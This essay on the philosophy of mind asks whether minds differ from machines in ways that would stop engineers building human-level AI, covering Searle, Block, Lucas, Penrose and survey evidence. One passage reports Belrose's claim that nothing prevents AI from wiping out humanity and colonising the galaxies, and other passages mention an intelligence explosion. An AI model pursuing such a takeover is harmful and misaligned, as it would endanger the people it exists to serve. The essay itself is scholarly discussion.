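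People seem more likely to endorse the idea of a soul when asked about free will. In *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* (2019), 77 percent of participants in the United States and 83 percent in Singapore agreed that free will requires an immaterial soul. Someone could agree with this and still believe that people have neither souls nor free will. But in both countries, people who agreed more strongly also tended to believe more strongly in free will, which suggests that most of those who agreed did not hold that view.

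Survey results about existing AI are hard to reconcile. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. Yet research described by the University of Waterloo found that most people attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT, and that heavier users attribute more. The results may differ partly because "some consciousness" is a vaguer and less demanding idea than pleasure or pain. It is unclear whether using ChatGPT leads people to see a mind in it or whether people who see a mind in it use it more.

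The thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which people became less inclined to think that agency and experience are unique to humans after they were exposed to large language models. They also rated their own agency and experience more highly.

### Experiments on intuitive dualism

Psychologists use "intuitive dualism" for the tendency to treat minds as separate from bodies, whether or not a person holds a theory about it. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* (2023) summarises two common kinds of experiment. In one, people consider which of a person's traits continue after death, and they tend to say that thoughts, such as those about one's wife, can continue without the body. In the other, they imagine that someone's body has been duplicated, and they tend to say that the replica would have the original person's scars but not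 their knowledge or beliefs.

The duplication result comes closest to the difference claim. Anyone who thinks an exact copy of a body would lack the original's beliefs should also expect a software copy of a brain to lack them, and should therefore doubt that emulation could work. But some participants may take "body" to mean everything except the brain, and a physicalist who read it that way would give the same answer.

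*Are You a Closet Dualist?* (2025) reports experiments that measured response speed instead of asking for opinions. Participants sorted words as quickly as they could into "body" or "mind", with each category paired with a physical description, "solid" or "airy". People usually respond faster when a pairing feels natural to them. Participants sorted body words faster when "body" was paired with "solid", and mind words faster when "mind" was paired with "airy". This happened even among participants who said they were physicalists.

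The result shows that people associate minds with airy things, but it is less clear that they believe minds are non-physical. Air is physical, and a physicalist may have picked up the association from a lifetime of hearing about ghosts and departing spirits, without holding the belief. Similarly, people can associate whales with fish while knowing that whales are mammals.

Psychologists disagree about whether intuitive dualism is universal and where it comes from. Most of the experiments used Western participants, but *The illusion of the mind–body divide* cites studies in which non-Western participants also contrasted minds with bodies, and notes that belief in spirits and an afterlife is common across cultures. It argues that learning alone does not explain why the tendency is so widespread. This evidence is suggestive, but if nearly every culture has stories about spirits, nearly every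 child could learn dualism from them. The paper also reports that the tendency is weaker in males, so even a universal tendency would vary in strength.

*Davinci the Dualist* examines whether dualist intuitions can be learned by testing two of OpenAI's older language models. The experimenters asked the models whether various traits would show up in a person's brain. GPT-3 treated thoughts as slightly less likely to show up there than other traits. The later, more capable GPT-3.5 consistently answered that thoughts would not show up, and its answers correlated with those of human participants. A system can therefore acquire a dualist pattern from text alone. This weakens the argument that dualist intuitions must be inborn, but it does not show how they began, because people with those intuitions wrote much of the text.

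There is also evidence that the dualist intuition is not always strong. SelfAwarePatterns' *Regular people*, a blog post, discusses research in which most people saw no difficulty in explaining the experience of pain physically. More of them saw a difficulty after the researchers prompted them, though many still did not. Philosophers who think consciousness cannot be explained physically often use pain as an example, so if dualism were both universal and strong, we would expect more people to object without a prompt.

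If how people learn or how their brains develop would make them feel that minds are non-physical whether or not this is true, then the popularity of the feeling is little reason to believe it, though it could still be correct.

### Do people who think minds are special expect less of machines?

The existing evidence is less direct than a test that asked each participant whether the mind is physical and which tasks no machine will ever perform.

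Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI would need subjective experience to perform various tasks at a human level. A majority of the public thought it would need experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The AI researchers did not give a majority "yes" for any task. Many members of the public therefore seem to believe that a machine that cannot feel could not do some tasks at a human level, while most AI researchers do not seem to believe this. The group figures do not show how many of the people who believe this also think that machines will never feel.

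Caviola and Saad's participants mostly treated a machine's capacity to feel as separate from its abilities. They gave a median probability of 27.5 percent that digital minds will arrive before artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Most therefore thought it at least as likely as not that machines would reach this level before any machine had experiences. Caviola and Saad caution that the answers may partly reflect confidence that general intelligence is coming soon, combined with uncertainty about consciousness.

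Chatbot users seem to make a similar distinction. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish the belief that an AI has experiences, such as emotions, from the belief that it is intelligent, meaning that it can reason and plan. A person can therefore think a chatbot reasons well without believing it has feelings.

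The survey question that comes closest to testing whether dualist philosophers expect less of AI is about John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but, by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols, gives replies that convince people outside that he is fluent. In the 2020 survey, 67 percent of the philosophers who answered said that the room does not understand Chinese, and 18 percent said that it does. Dualists about consciousness were less likely than others to say that it understands, with a correlation of −0.35 between the two answers. But Searle stipulated that the replies are perfect, so a philosopher can deny that the room understands Chinese without predicting that a machine would give worse answers.

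## What kind of difference would block engineering

Suppose minds really do have a feature that nothing else has. Engineers could still build a machine that performs as well as a person unless that feature met four conditions:

1. It changes behaviour, so that anything without it performs worse.
2. No other route leads to the same performance.
3. It resists modelling, so that nobody can build a working imitation of it.
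4. Nobody can produce it artificially, or harness it where it already exists.

The list is new, but it builds on Chalmers's 2010 replies to people who doubt that human-level AI is possible. If a feature fails any one of the conditions, engineers can do without it, get the same result by other means, imitate it or obtain it. A feature that met all the conditions would permanently prevent engineers from matching some human performance.

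### Why a feature would have to meet all four

A difference between minds and physical systems could block engineering only if it affected behaviour. If two engineers design equally good computer chips and only one of them has an inner life, the chips still run equally fast. The difference would also have to affect the abilities needed for engineering. Suppose people had a feature that machines lacked, and it made them better at consoling a friend but no better at programming. Engineers could then still build a machine that programs better than they do, which might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

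Evidence that people use a special feature to do a task does not show that the task requires it. A sensor, for example, can detect sour milk without any sensation of smell. To show that nothing could do the task without the feature, someone would have to rule out every other method, including those nobody has invented yet.

If engineers can't work around the feature, they can try to imitate it. They would need to know what it contributes in each situation, but not what it consists of. Turing (1950) pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, which moves between a finite number of definite states. The material makes no difference, so a computer could also mimic a non-physical mind that moved between such states by fixed rules. Being non-physical is therefore not enough for a feature to meet this condition. It isn't necessary either,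 since Landgrebe and Smith claim that the brain resists modelling and their argument doesn't appeal to anything non-physical.

People can also use things they cannot model. Bakers raised bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Likewise, non-computable physics of the kind Penrose proposes would not stop engineers who could build the same physical processes into a machine. Parents already produce new minds without understanding how. Anyone who thinks people could never produce the special feature artificially has to explain why it appears whenever a human brain develops normally, but could never appear in anything people assemble, or in living neurons they grow and connect to a machine.

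The table applies the conditions to five positions. One is Searle's view, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), that brains produce understanding through causal powers that no program has merely by being a program. A "soul" here means something non-physical that acts on the brain.

| Position | Changes behaviour? | No other route? | Resists modelling? | Impossible to make or harness? | Blocks engineering? |
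|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property dualism | Not if physical causes are sufficient | No, physical processes would be enough | Not as far as behaviour goes | Unknown | No |
| Searle's causal powers | Not necessarily | No, a program might give the same answers | Their effects on behaviour need not | No, a man-made machine might have them | No |
| A soul that obeys laws | Yes | Unproven | Not if the laws are computable | Unproven | Probably not |
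| A soul that obeys no laws | Yes | Unproven | Yes, at least in detail | Unproven | Only if both unproven claims are true |
| Non-computable physics | Yes, if Penrose is right | Unproven | Yes, for ordinary computers | No, if brains can use it, machines might too | It might block computers, but not engineering |

The first row fits property dualists who think that physical causes account for everything people do. Other property dualists think that conscious states also affect the body, and their position is closer to one of the two rows about souls. None of the five positions gets a plain "yes" under "no other route", because each is a theory of how people think and includes little about other ways to get the same results.

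### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's thought experiment is probably the best-known reason for denying that computers understand anything. He was responding to claims about programs such as Roger Schank's at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, and Schank's program could make the same kind of inference because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understood the story.

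Searle imagines himself in the Chinese room, doing this program's work by hand. He has three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a list of questions, and they call the symbols he passes out "answers", but he doesn't know this. They also give him stories in English. His answers are as good as a native speaker's in both languages, but he knows that he is reading about hamburgers only when the stories are in English.

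Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. In the room, he has everything the program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He lacks intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an earlier story with the same moral, published by Anatoly Mickevich in 1961. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero takes this as proof that simulated thinking isn't thinking. But the students did produce a usable translation.

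When Searle published his argument, he included answers to the replies he had heard most often while presenting it at several universities. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the paper, and that system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that his head would now contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the supposed Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another.

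His answer relies on the intuition that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing made up of the man and his rules could. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole tries to weaken this intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons might find it implausible that they collectively understand English, but they would be wrong. Cole's example shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether the whole system understands it, though it doesn't prove that the system does.

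In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the world. Searle puts himself inside the robot instead. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but he thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand them.

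Other critics combine these replies and imagine a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves exactly like a person. Searle agrees that people would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind, but only until they learned that a formal program controlled it. Turing had noticed this reaction thirty years earlier. He wrote that when someone explains how a machine might do something supposedly beyond machines, listeners tend to be unimpressed, because the method has to be mechanical and they think it "really rather base".

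Searle thinks two more replies miss the point. One is that people judge whether others understand by how they behave, so they should judge computers the same way. He answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how people detect it. The other is that engineers may one day build machines with whatever causal processes understanding requires. Searle has no real objection to this, except that it abandons the original thesis that the right program is sufficient for understanding.

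These replies all concern whether anything in the room understands Chinese, not how good its answers are. Searle says that a system can have human capacities without intentionality, citing his desk adding machine as an example. So if his argument works, it shows that perfect answers don't require understanding, which makes it harder to argue that machines will perform badly because they don't understand.

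Searle doesn't think minds are beyond engineering either. He compares intentionality to photosynthesis and milk production, which are biological processes with particular chemical causes. His answer to whether a man-made machine could think is "obviously, yes", provided it has a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He thinks other chemical principles might also work. In Scientific American in 1990, he allowed that, for all anyone knew, a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible. He accused supporters of strong AI of being the real dualists, since they treat the mind as a program with no essential connection to any brain.

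Searle remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and asks why a simulation of understanding would actually understand. This may seem to set a limit on performance. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, replies that it depends on the property. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts of a system affect each other. Chalmers thinks consciousness is like this too, which Searle would deny. They could still agree about performance, because a workable circuit diagram drawn by a simulated engineer is still a workable circuit diagram.

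### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacks the behavioural sense of intelligence more directly. He considers the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, in his opinion, no intelligence at all.

A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin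 with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on for the hour. The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replies with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other, so in effect they are playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until people find out what he is doing. Block takes this to show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already depends partly on how someone produces a performance.

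Another objection is that, by Block's reasoning, every machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block replies that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it displayed would be its own, much as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped produce it. He also thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent just because they process information differently from us. He objects to one way of producing answers, but not to engineered intelligence in general.

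Block also considers the objection that the table would be too big to build. He assumes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

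Logical possibility is enough for Block's purpose, but engineers can build only what is physically possible. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test a machine of this kind could survive. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, so a conversation carries β = 16.7 bits per second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles about 17 times a second. If the machine's memory has radius r and holds αr³ bits, it can cope with a test lasting about

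t = log₂(αr³) / β seconds.

Because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the memory, multiplying the volume by a thousand adds just 0.6 seconds. Shieber first assumed that the memory filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. He called this a gross overestimate, and it gave a limit of 37 seconds. Answers can't travel from the memory to the judge faster than light, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. For a memory with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber remarks that a test of a few seconds is no Turing test at all.

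*Behaviorism and psychologism* resists Block's conclusion in another way, by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Others might require that an intelligent system avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this requirement concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processes.

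Block describes a second machine, which doesn't have the same size problem. It calculates the paths of all the elementary particles in someone's body and uses the results to control a robot, which acts exactly as that person would. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because when it seems to be doing philosophy, it is only computing the paths of particles. For an engineer, the important part is that the robot writes the same philosophy papers as the original person.

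Block may well be right that "intelligence" in its ordinary sense depends on internal processes, but his machines are still intelligent in the behavioural sense, by stipulation. The lookup table would be a poor way to start an intelligence explosion, because its programmers have already thought of every clever reply in it. It could never produce a chip design that was new to all of them. But this limit comes from storing answers in advance, so it doesn't apply to a machine that works out its own.

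### Dualists who set no limit on ability

Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness and still expects human-level AI. He reconciles these views in *Mind Uploading*. Complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might be enough to tell whether it is intelligent, because intelligence is a matter of what the system does. But he thinks it would leave open whether the system has experiences and what they are like. He illustrates this with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all about the physical processes involved in seeing colour, but not what it is like to see red.

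If he is right, there is a difference between minds and ordinary physical systems, but it concerns experience, not ability. Chalmers thinks that a good enough copy of a brain would also be conscious. Like some of Caviola and Saad's participants, he relies on the gradual replacement argument. If tiny machines replaced someone's neurons one at a time, the person's experience might vanish suddenly, fade away or stay the same. He finds it hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end it. He also finds fading implausible, because the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed while, say, losing all experience of colour. A biological theorist of consciousness can reject this argument and hold that experience would disappear. But the thought experiment assumes that behaviour stays the same throughout, so the disagreement isn't about what the finished machine could do. Chalmers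 says that a computer copy of this kind would be impossible only if some part of the brain's processing is non-computable.

In *AIs are not people*, an essay from August 2026, Belrose (2026) sees a deep difference between living things and computers but no limit on AI's ability. Belrose, a former researcher in interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally), used to assume that a sufficiently advanced AI could be a conscious person, but now argues that no AI can ever be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Belrose's reason is that a program can be paused, reset and copied perfectly, whereas a living thing organises itself and can never return to an earlier state.

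Belrose explicitly does not assume any limit on how intelligent AI could become, and writes that, barring divine intervention, nothing prevents AI from wiping out humanity, colonising the galaxies and lasting for billions of years. Belrose also compares real and fake consciousness to real and counterfeit banknotes, which people may be able to tell apart only by tracing where they came from. If the difference lies in a thing's history, it needn't affect performance, because two things with different histories can behave identically.

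Belrose also argues that silicon is the wrong material for consciousness, just as breadsticks are the wrong material for a bridge. The comparison might suggest a limit on ability too, because a breadstick bridge would collapse, but Belrose applies it only to consciousness.

Other researchers hope to build consciousness. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, proposes experiments to test the idea that consciousness is a property of certain computational systems, whatever they are made of. He plans to study whether networks of simple learning models develop a shared model of themselves as they communicate. If the idea is correct, engineers would be able to produce consciousness, so it would not stop them even if it were essential to human thought.

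### Souls that act on the brain

Interactionist dualism, which Chalmers calls a strong form of Cartesian dualism, is a more serious threat to engineered intelligence. He concedes that if nobody can emulate or artificially create the non-physical processes involved, "it may be that human-level AI is impossible". He thinks there is little evidence for a dualism this strong, since the weight of evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical. How good that evidence is depends largely on the case for causal closure. Chalmers adds that even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, there is little reason to think engineers couldn't emulate its role.

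The second point applies even if the dualist is right about the brain. Suppose that a soul receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles according to laws. Scientists could study those laws by recording the signals that go in and come out. If the laws were computable, a computer could follow them and send the same signals, whether or not it had a soul.

A soul that obeyed no laws would be harder to imitate, but it is also harder to see how it could make anyone intelligent. A good mathematician gets the right answer far more often than chance would allow, so whatever guides her cannot be acting at random. If her soul reliably improves her answers, there is a pattern in them, and engineers could try to train a machine on thousands of her proofs. A dualist could reply that the pattern may be useless to them. Even knowing that she is always right wouldn't tell them her next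 answer, and a machine might learn to solve only the easy problems. This reply is coherent, but the dualist would then need to show that people can solve some problems only with the help of a soul, and that no other method would solve them.

In his reply to the theological objection, Turing considered whether a machine could have a soul. He accepted no part of the objection but answered it in theological terms. He argued that God is surely free to give a soul to an elephant, though we might expect this only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs. He thought the same was true of machines. People who built a suitable machine would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do, because both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

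On the theological view, parents don't know how to make a soul. They produce a body, and the soul comes with it. They therefore already have a dependable way of bringing thinking beings into the world, even though they don't make the most important part. To conclude that engineered intelligence is impossible, a believer would have to explain why God gives a soul to every child but would refuse one to every machine, however suitable. There may be a good theological reason, but it would have to concern God's intentions. The fact that souls are not physical wouldn't explain the difference, since children's bodies are physical too.

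Turing called his own reply "mere speculation" and was not impressed by theological arguments of any kind. He pointed out that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against the idea that the Earth moves. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) defends the theological objection and doubts that Turing's brief reply refuted it.

### Does reliable performance require understanding?

Searle and Block both assume that something could give perfect answers without understanding them. The best defence of the difference claim is to reject this assumption. On this view, understanding makes people reliable, and a machine without it will do well on familiar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones, because it cannot tell when a pattern no longer applies. For example, a program might have learned that customers who storm out of restaurants haven't eaten. It would then misread a story in which the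 customer first took several bites of his hamburger to make sure it was as bad as it looked.

Examiners already rely on a link between understanding and performance. Turing mentions the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. It is hard to prepare for such questions by memorising answers, because each depends on the last.

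Shieber's calculation partly supports this defence. If no physically possible machine can get through a minute of conversation by memory alone, anything that does well for an hour must be doing something more. Shieber (2006) argues that a Turing test can therefore reveal the internal qualities that Block asks for, if people accept statistical rather than logical proof. A machine could still pass by lucky guessing, but the chance is too small to matter.

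However, if reliable performance requires understanding, then a machine that performs reliably must understand, and its success would count against the claim that machines can't. Anyone who uses this defence therefore has to predict that machines will fail, and needs some independent reason to think that they will never understand. The Chinese room might provide one. A defender could agree with Searle that nobody understands Chinese just by following a program, drop his stipulation that the answers are perfect, and predict that the answers would eventually go wrong. But Searle's argument is only about programs. He thinks that a machine with the right causal powers could understand, so even if the prediction came true, engineers could try to build one.

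Unlike the thought experiments, this version of the claim can be tested. A defender would first have to name a task that requires understanding, before seeing the results, because it is too easy to decide later that whatever machines have mastered never required it. The testers would then use problems that could not have been in the machine's training data. They could change details that affect the answer and details that don't, and question the machine about its reasons. People would have to take the same test, because they also make mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

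One machine's failure would be weak evidence that engineered intelligence is impossible, since the next machine might do better. The evidence would be stronger if machines of very different designs kept failing in the same way, however much training they had, while competent people did not. Failures that became rarer with each new design would be evidence against the claim, even if people disagreed about whether the machines understood what they were doing.

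## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and computability

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed to have a mathematical proof that machines will never match the mind, whereas most people who hold this view offer it as a prediction. Lucas argued that for any machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement that the machine can never prove but that people can see is true. His argument relies mainly on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

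### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms (starting assumptions) and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be precise enough for a computer to check whether a supposed proof is correct. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1. A system is complete if it proves or disproves every statement in its language.

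Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with basic axioms for both adding and multiplying whole numbers is incomplete, meaning that there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a theory that covers only the addition of whole numbers can be complete, and so can Euclidean geometry.

Gödel proved this by constructing one. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. "This formula has a proof in system F" then becomes a claim about whole numbers, which F can express. He also needed a sentence that refers to itself. It can't simply contain its own code number, because writing out the number would make the sentence longer and so change the number. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, spells out the standard way round this:

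1. Define an operation called diag. It takes the code number of a formula with a blank in it, fills the blank with that same number, and gives the code number of the resulting sentence.
2. Write the formula "the sentence with code number diag(x) has no proof in F", where x is the blank. Call this formula's code number c.
3. Fill the blank with c. The result is the sentence G: "the sentence with code number diag(c) has no proof in F".
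4. Work out which sentence has the code number diag(c). It is the one we get by filling the blank in formula c with c, which is G itself.

G is therefore true if, and only if, G has no proof in F. If F proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that F can carry out. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F can't disprove G either. J. Barkley Rosser later avoided that assumption by using a different sentence.

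Although G is unprovable in F, anyone can add it to F as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves it in one line. But Wrigley points out in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that the larger system has its own Gödel sentence.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The proof depends on F being able to reproduce the reasoning above. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that F itself can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible unless F is inconsistent. The same conditional is the main source of difficulty for Lucas's argument.

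### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms. Whatever the machine produces as true therefore corresponds to the theorems of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
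4. A person looking at the system from outside can see that the sentence is true.
5. For every machine, then, there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas allows the machine to make random choices, for example by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in the last half-minute, but only between valid steps. If it sometimes added a number to one side of an equation and not the other, it would soon produce a contradiction.

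One response is to give the machine the sentence it lacks, but Lucas answers that this produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. An engineer might program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. The machine would still follow a finite rule for generating them, so some Gödel sentence would be missing from its infinite list. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent presents a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

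Turing objected in 1950 that a person can win such a victory over only one machine at a time. Lucas replies that he is trying to show only that minds and machines differ, not that minds are superior. He concedes that the question the machine cannot answer is "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He also thinks people will be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that a machine may far outdo people in nearly every respect.

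These concessions greatly weaken the argument as an objection to a singularity. Even if Lucas is right and a machine's only weakness is its own Gödel sentence, the machine might still design computer chips and write programs better than anyone alive, and its successors might do better again. To rule this out, Lucas would need to show that designing machines requires seeing the truth of such sentences, which he doesn't try to do.

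Lucas believes that minds differ in kind from machines, but he doesn't rule out engineering a mind. Turing had suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might suddenly begin to have ideas of its own, as a nuclear pile above a critical size suddenly sustains a reaction. Lucas grants that this might happen and that the result would have "a mind of its own". He would then refuse to call it a machine, because nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts, and he would say that people had found a second way of bringing minds into the world.

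### Can people tell whether a system is consistent?

The most common objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is to step 4. Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and a machine that works by F can prove this too. To go beyond the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent. Chalmers argues that if a sound formal system (one that proves only truths) captured all our reasoning, we should expect to be able to prove the conditional but not the system's consistency, which is our situation as far as anyone can tell.

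Lucas's argument looks convincing partly because textbooks illustrate Gödel's theorem with familiar systems. Nearly all mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But Raatikainen points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that confidence falls as systems become stronger and less familiar, and that intuition may not help at all with a complicated new one. A system that described everything a human mathematician can prove would probably be complicated and unfamiliar.

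Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether a formal system is consistent by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. Logicians can state the hypothesis so that a finite calculation would refute it if it were false. The enlarged system is therefore consistent only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. Someone who could tell whether any given system was consistent could settle every conjecture of this type. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, since it would already put them beyond any computer, which is what he is trying to prove.

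Lucas replies that people can go outside a system and argue informally that it is consistent. Logicians do have consistency proofs for some systems, including Gerhard Gentzen's for arithmetic, but Lucas notes that such a proof relies on further assumptions, whose consistency people can also question. Raatikainen argues that if the informal argument gives less than mathematical certainty, a machine could have the same sort of evidence. If it does give certainty, but nobody could ever formalise it, then Lucas is assuming that people have proofs beyond any formal system, which is an even stronger claim than the one he set out to establish.

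The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised another objection to step 4, that a system describing a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports Lucas's answer that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help him write the sentence down, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent.

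Step 3 applies only to consistent systems, and Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas agrees that people contradict themselves but calls these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people withdraw something when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent system proves everything, and nobody is willing to assert everything. This answers the crudest version of the objection well, but it is less effective against a contradiction hidden so deep that nobody has met it. Lucas acknowledges that the intuitive theory of sets contained one for years before mathematicians noticed. Also, in some logics a contradiction does not imply everything, so a machine that used one could contradict itself without asserting that 0 = 1.

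Even so, supporters of AI would be unwise to rely only on the reply that human reasoning is inconsistent. They would be conceding that no sound machine could match human arithmetic, and that people see the truth of Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound. Chalmers finds this implausible and is willing to assume that people are fundamentally sound. The objection to step 4 works even on that assumption.

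The philosopher C. H. Whiteley challenged the move from step 4 to step 5 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. Nobody concludes that Lucas has a different kind of mind. Being unable to assert a particular sentence about oneself may therefore be a limit that people and machines share.

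Raatikainen also finds a gap in step 2. A Turing machine only produces strings of symbols, and somebody has to choose a code for reading them as statements. The same machine can correspond to different theories under different codes, so strictly speaking it has no Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas could close this gap by asking whether any formal theory captures everything people can prove, but he would still have to address the question of consistency.

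### Penrose's versions of 1989 and 1994

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Roger Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's but based it on Turing's theorem that no procedure solves the halting problem in every case. In his retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) agreed that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines.

Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A to find programs that run for ever. Given program number q and input n, A stops only if program q never stops on input n. If we always give A the same number twice, as in A(n, n), we have a program with one input, which has its own number, k. Running program k on input k is therefore the same computation as A(k, k). If that computation stopped, it would follow that program k never stops on input k, which is a contradiction. So the computation runs for ever, but A can't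 be used to show this. Anyone who knows that A is reliable, however, can show it by this argument.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find mathematical truths. Chalmers and Koellner accept this, but the conclusion does not rule out that mathematicians use a sound algorithm whose soundness none of them could ever establish.

Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his second book on the subject, grants that it is logically possible that mathematicians follow an algorithm that nobody could fathom, but argues that this is far-fetched. Mathematicians seem to follow ideas that they understand. He also asks how such an algorithm could have evolved. It would have to give correct answers to subtle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our remote ancestors had no use for those. He thinks it more likely that natural selection favoured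 a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational.

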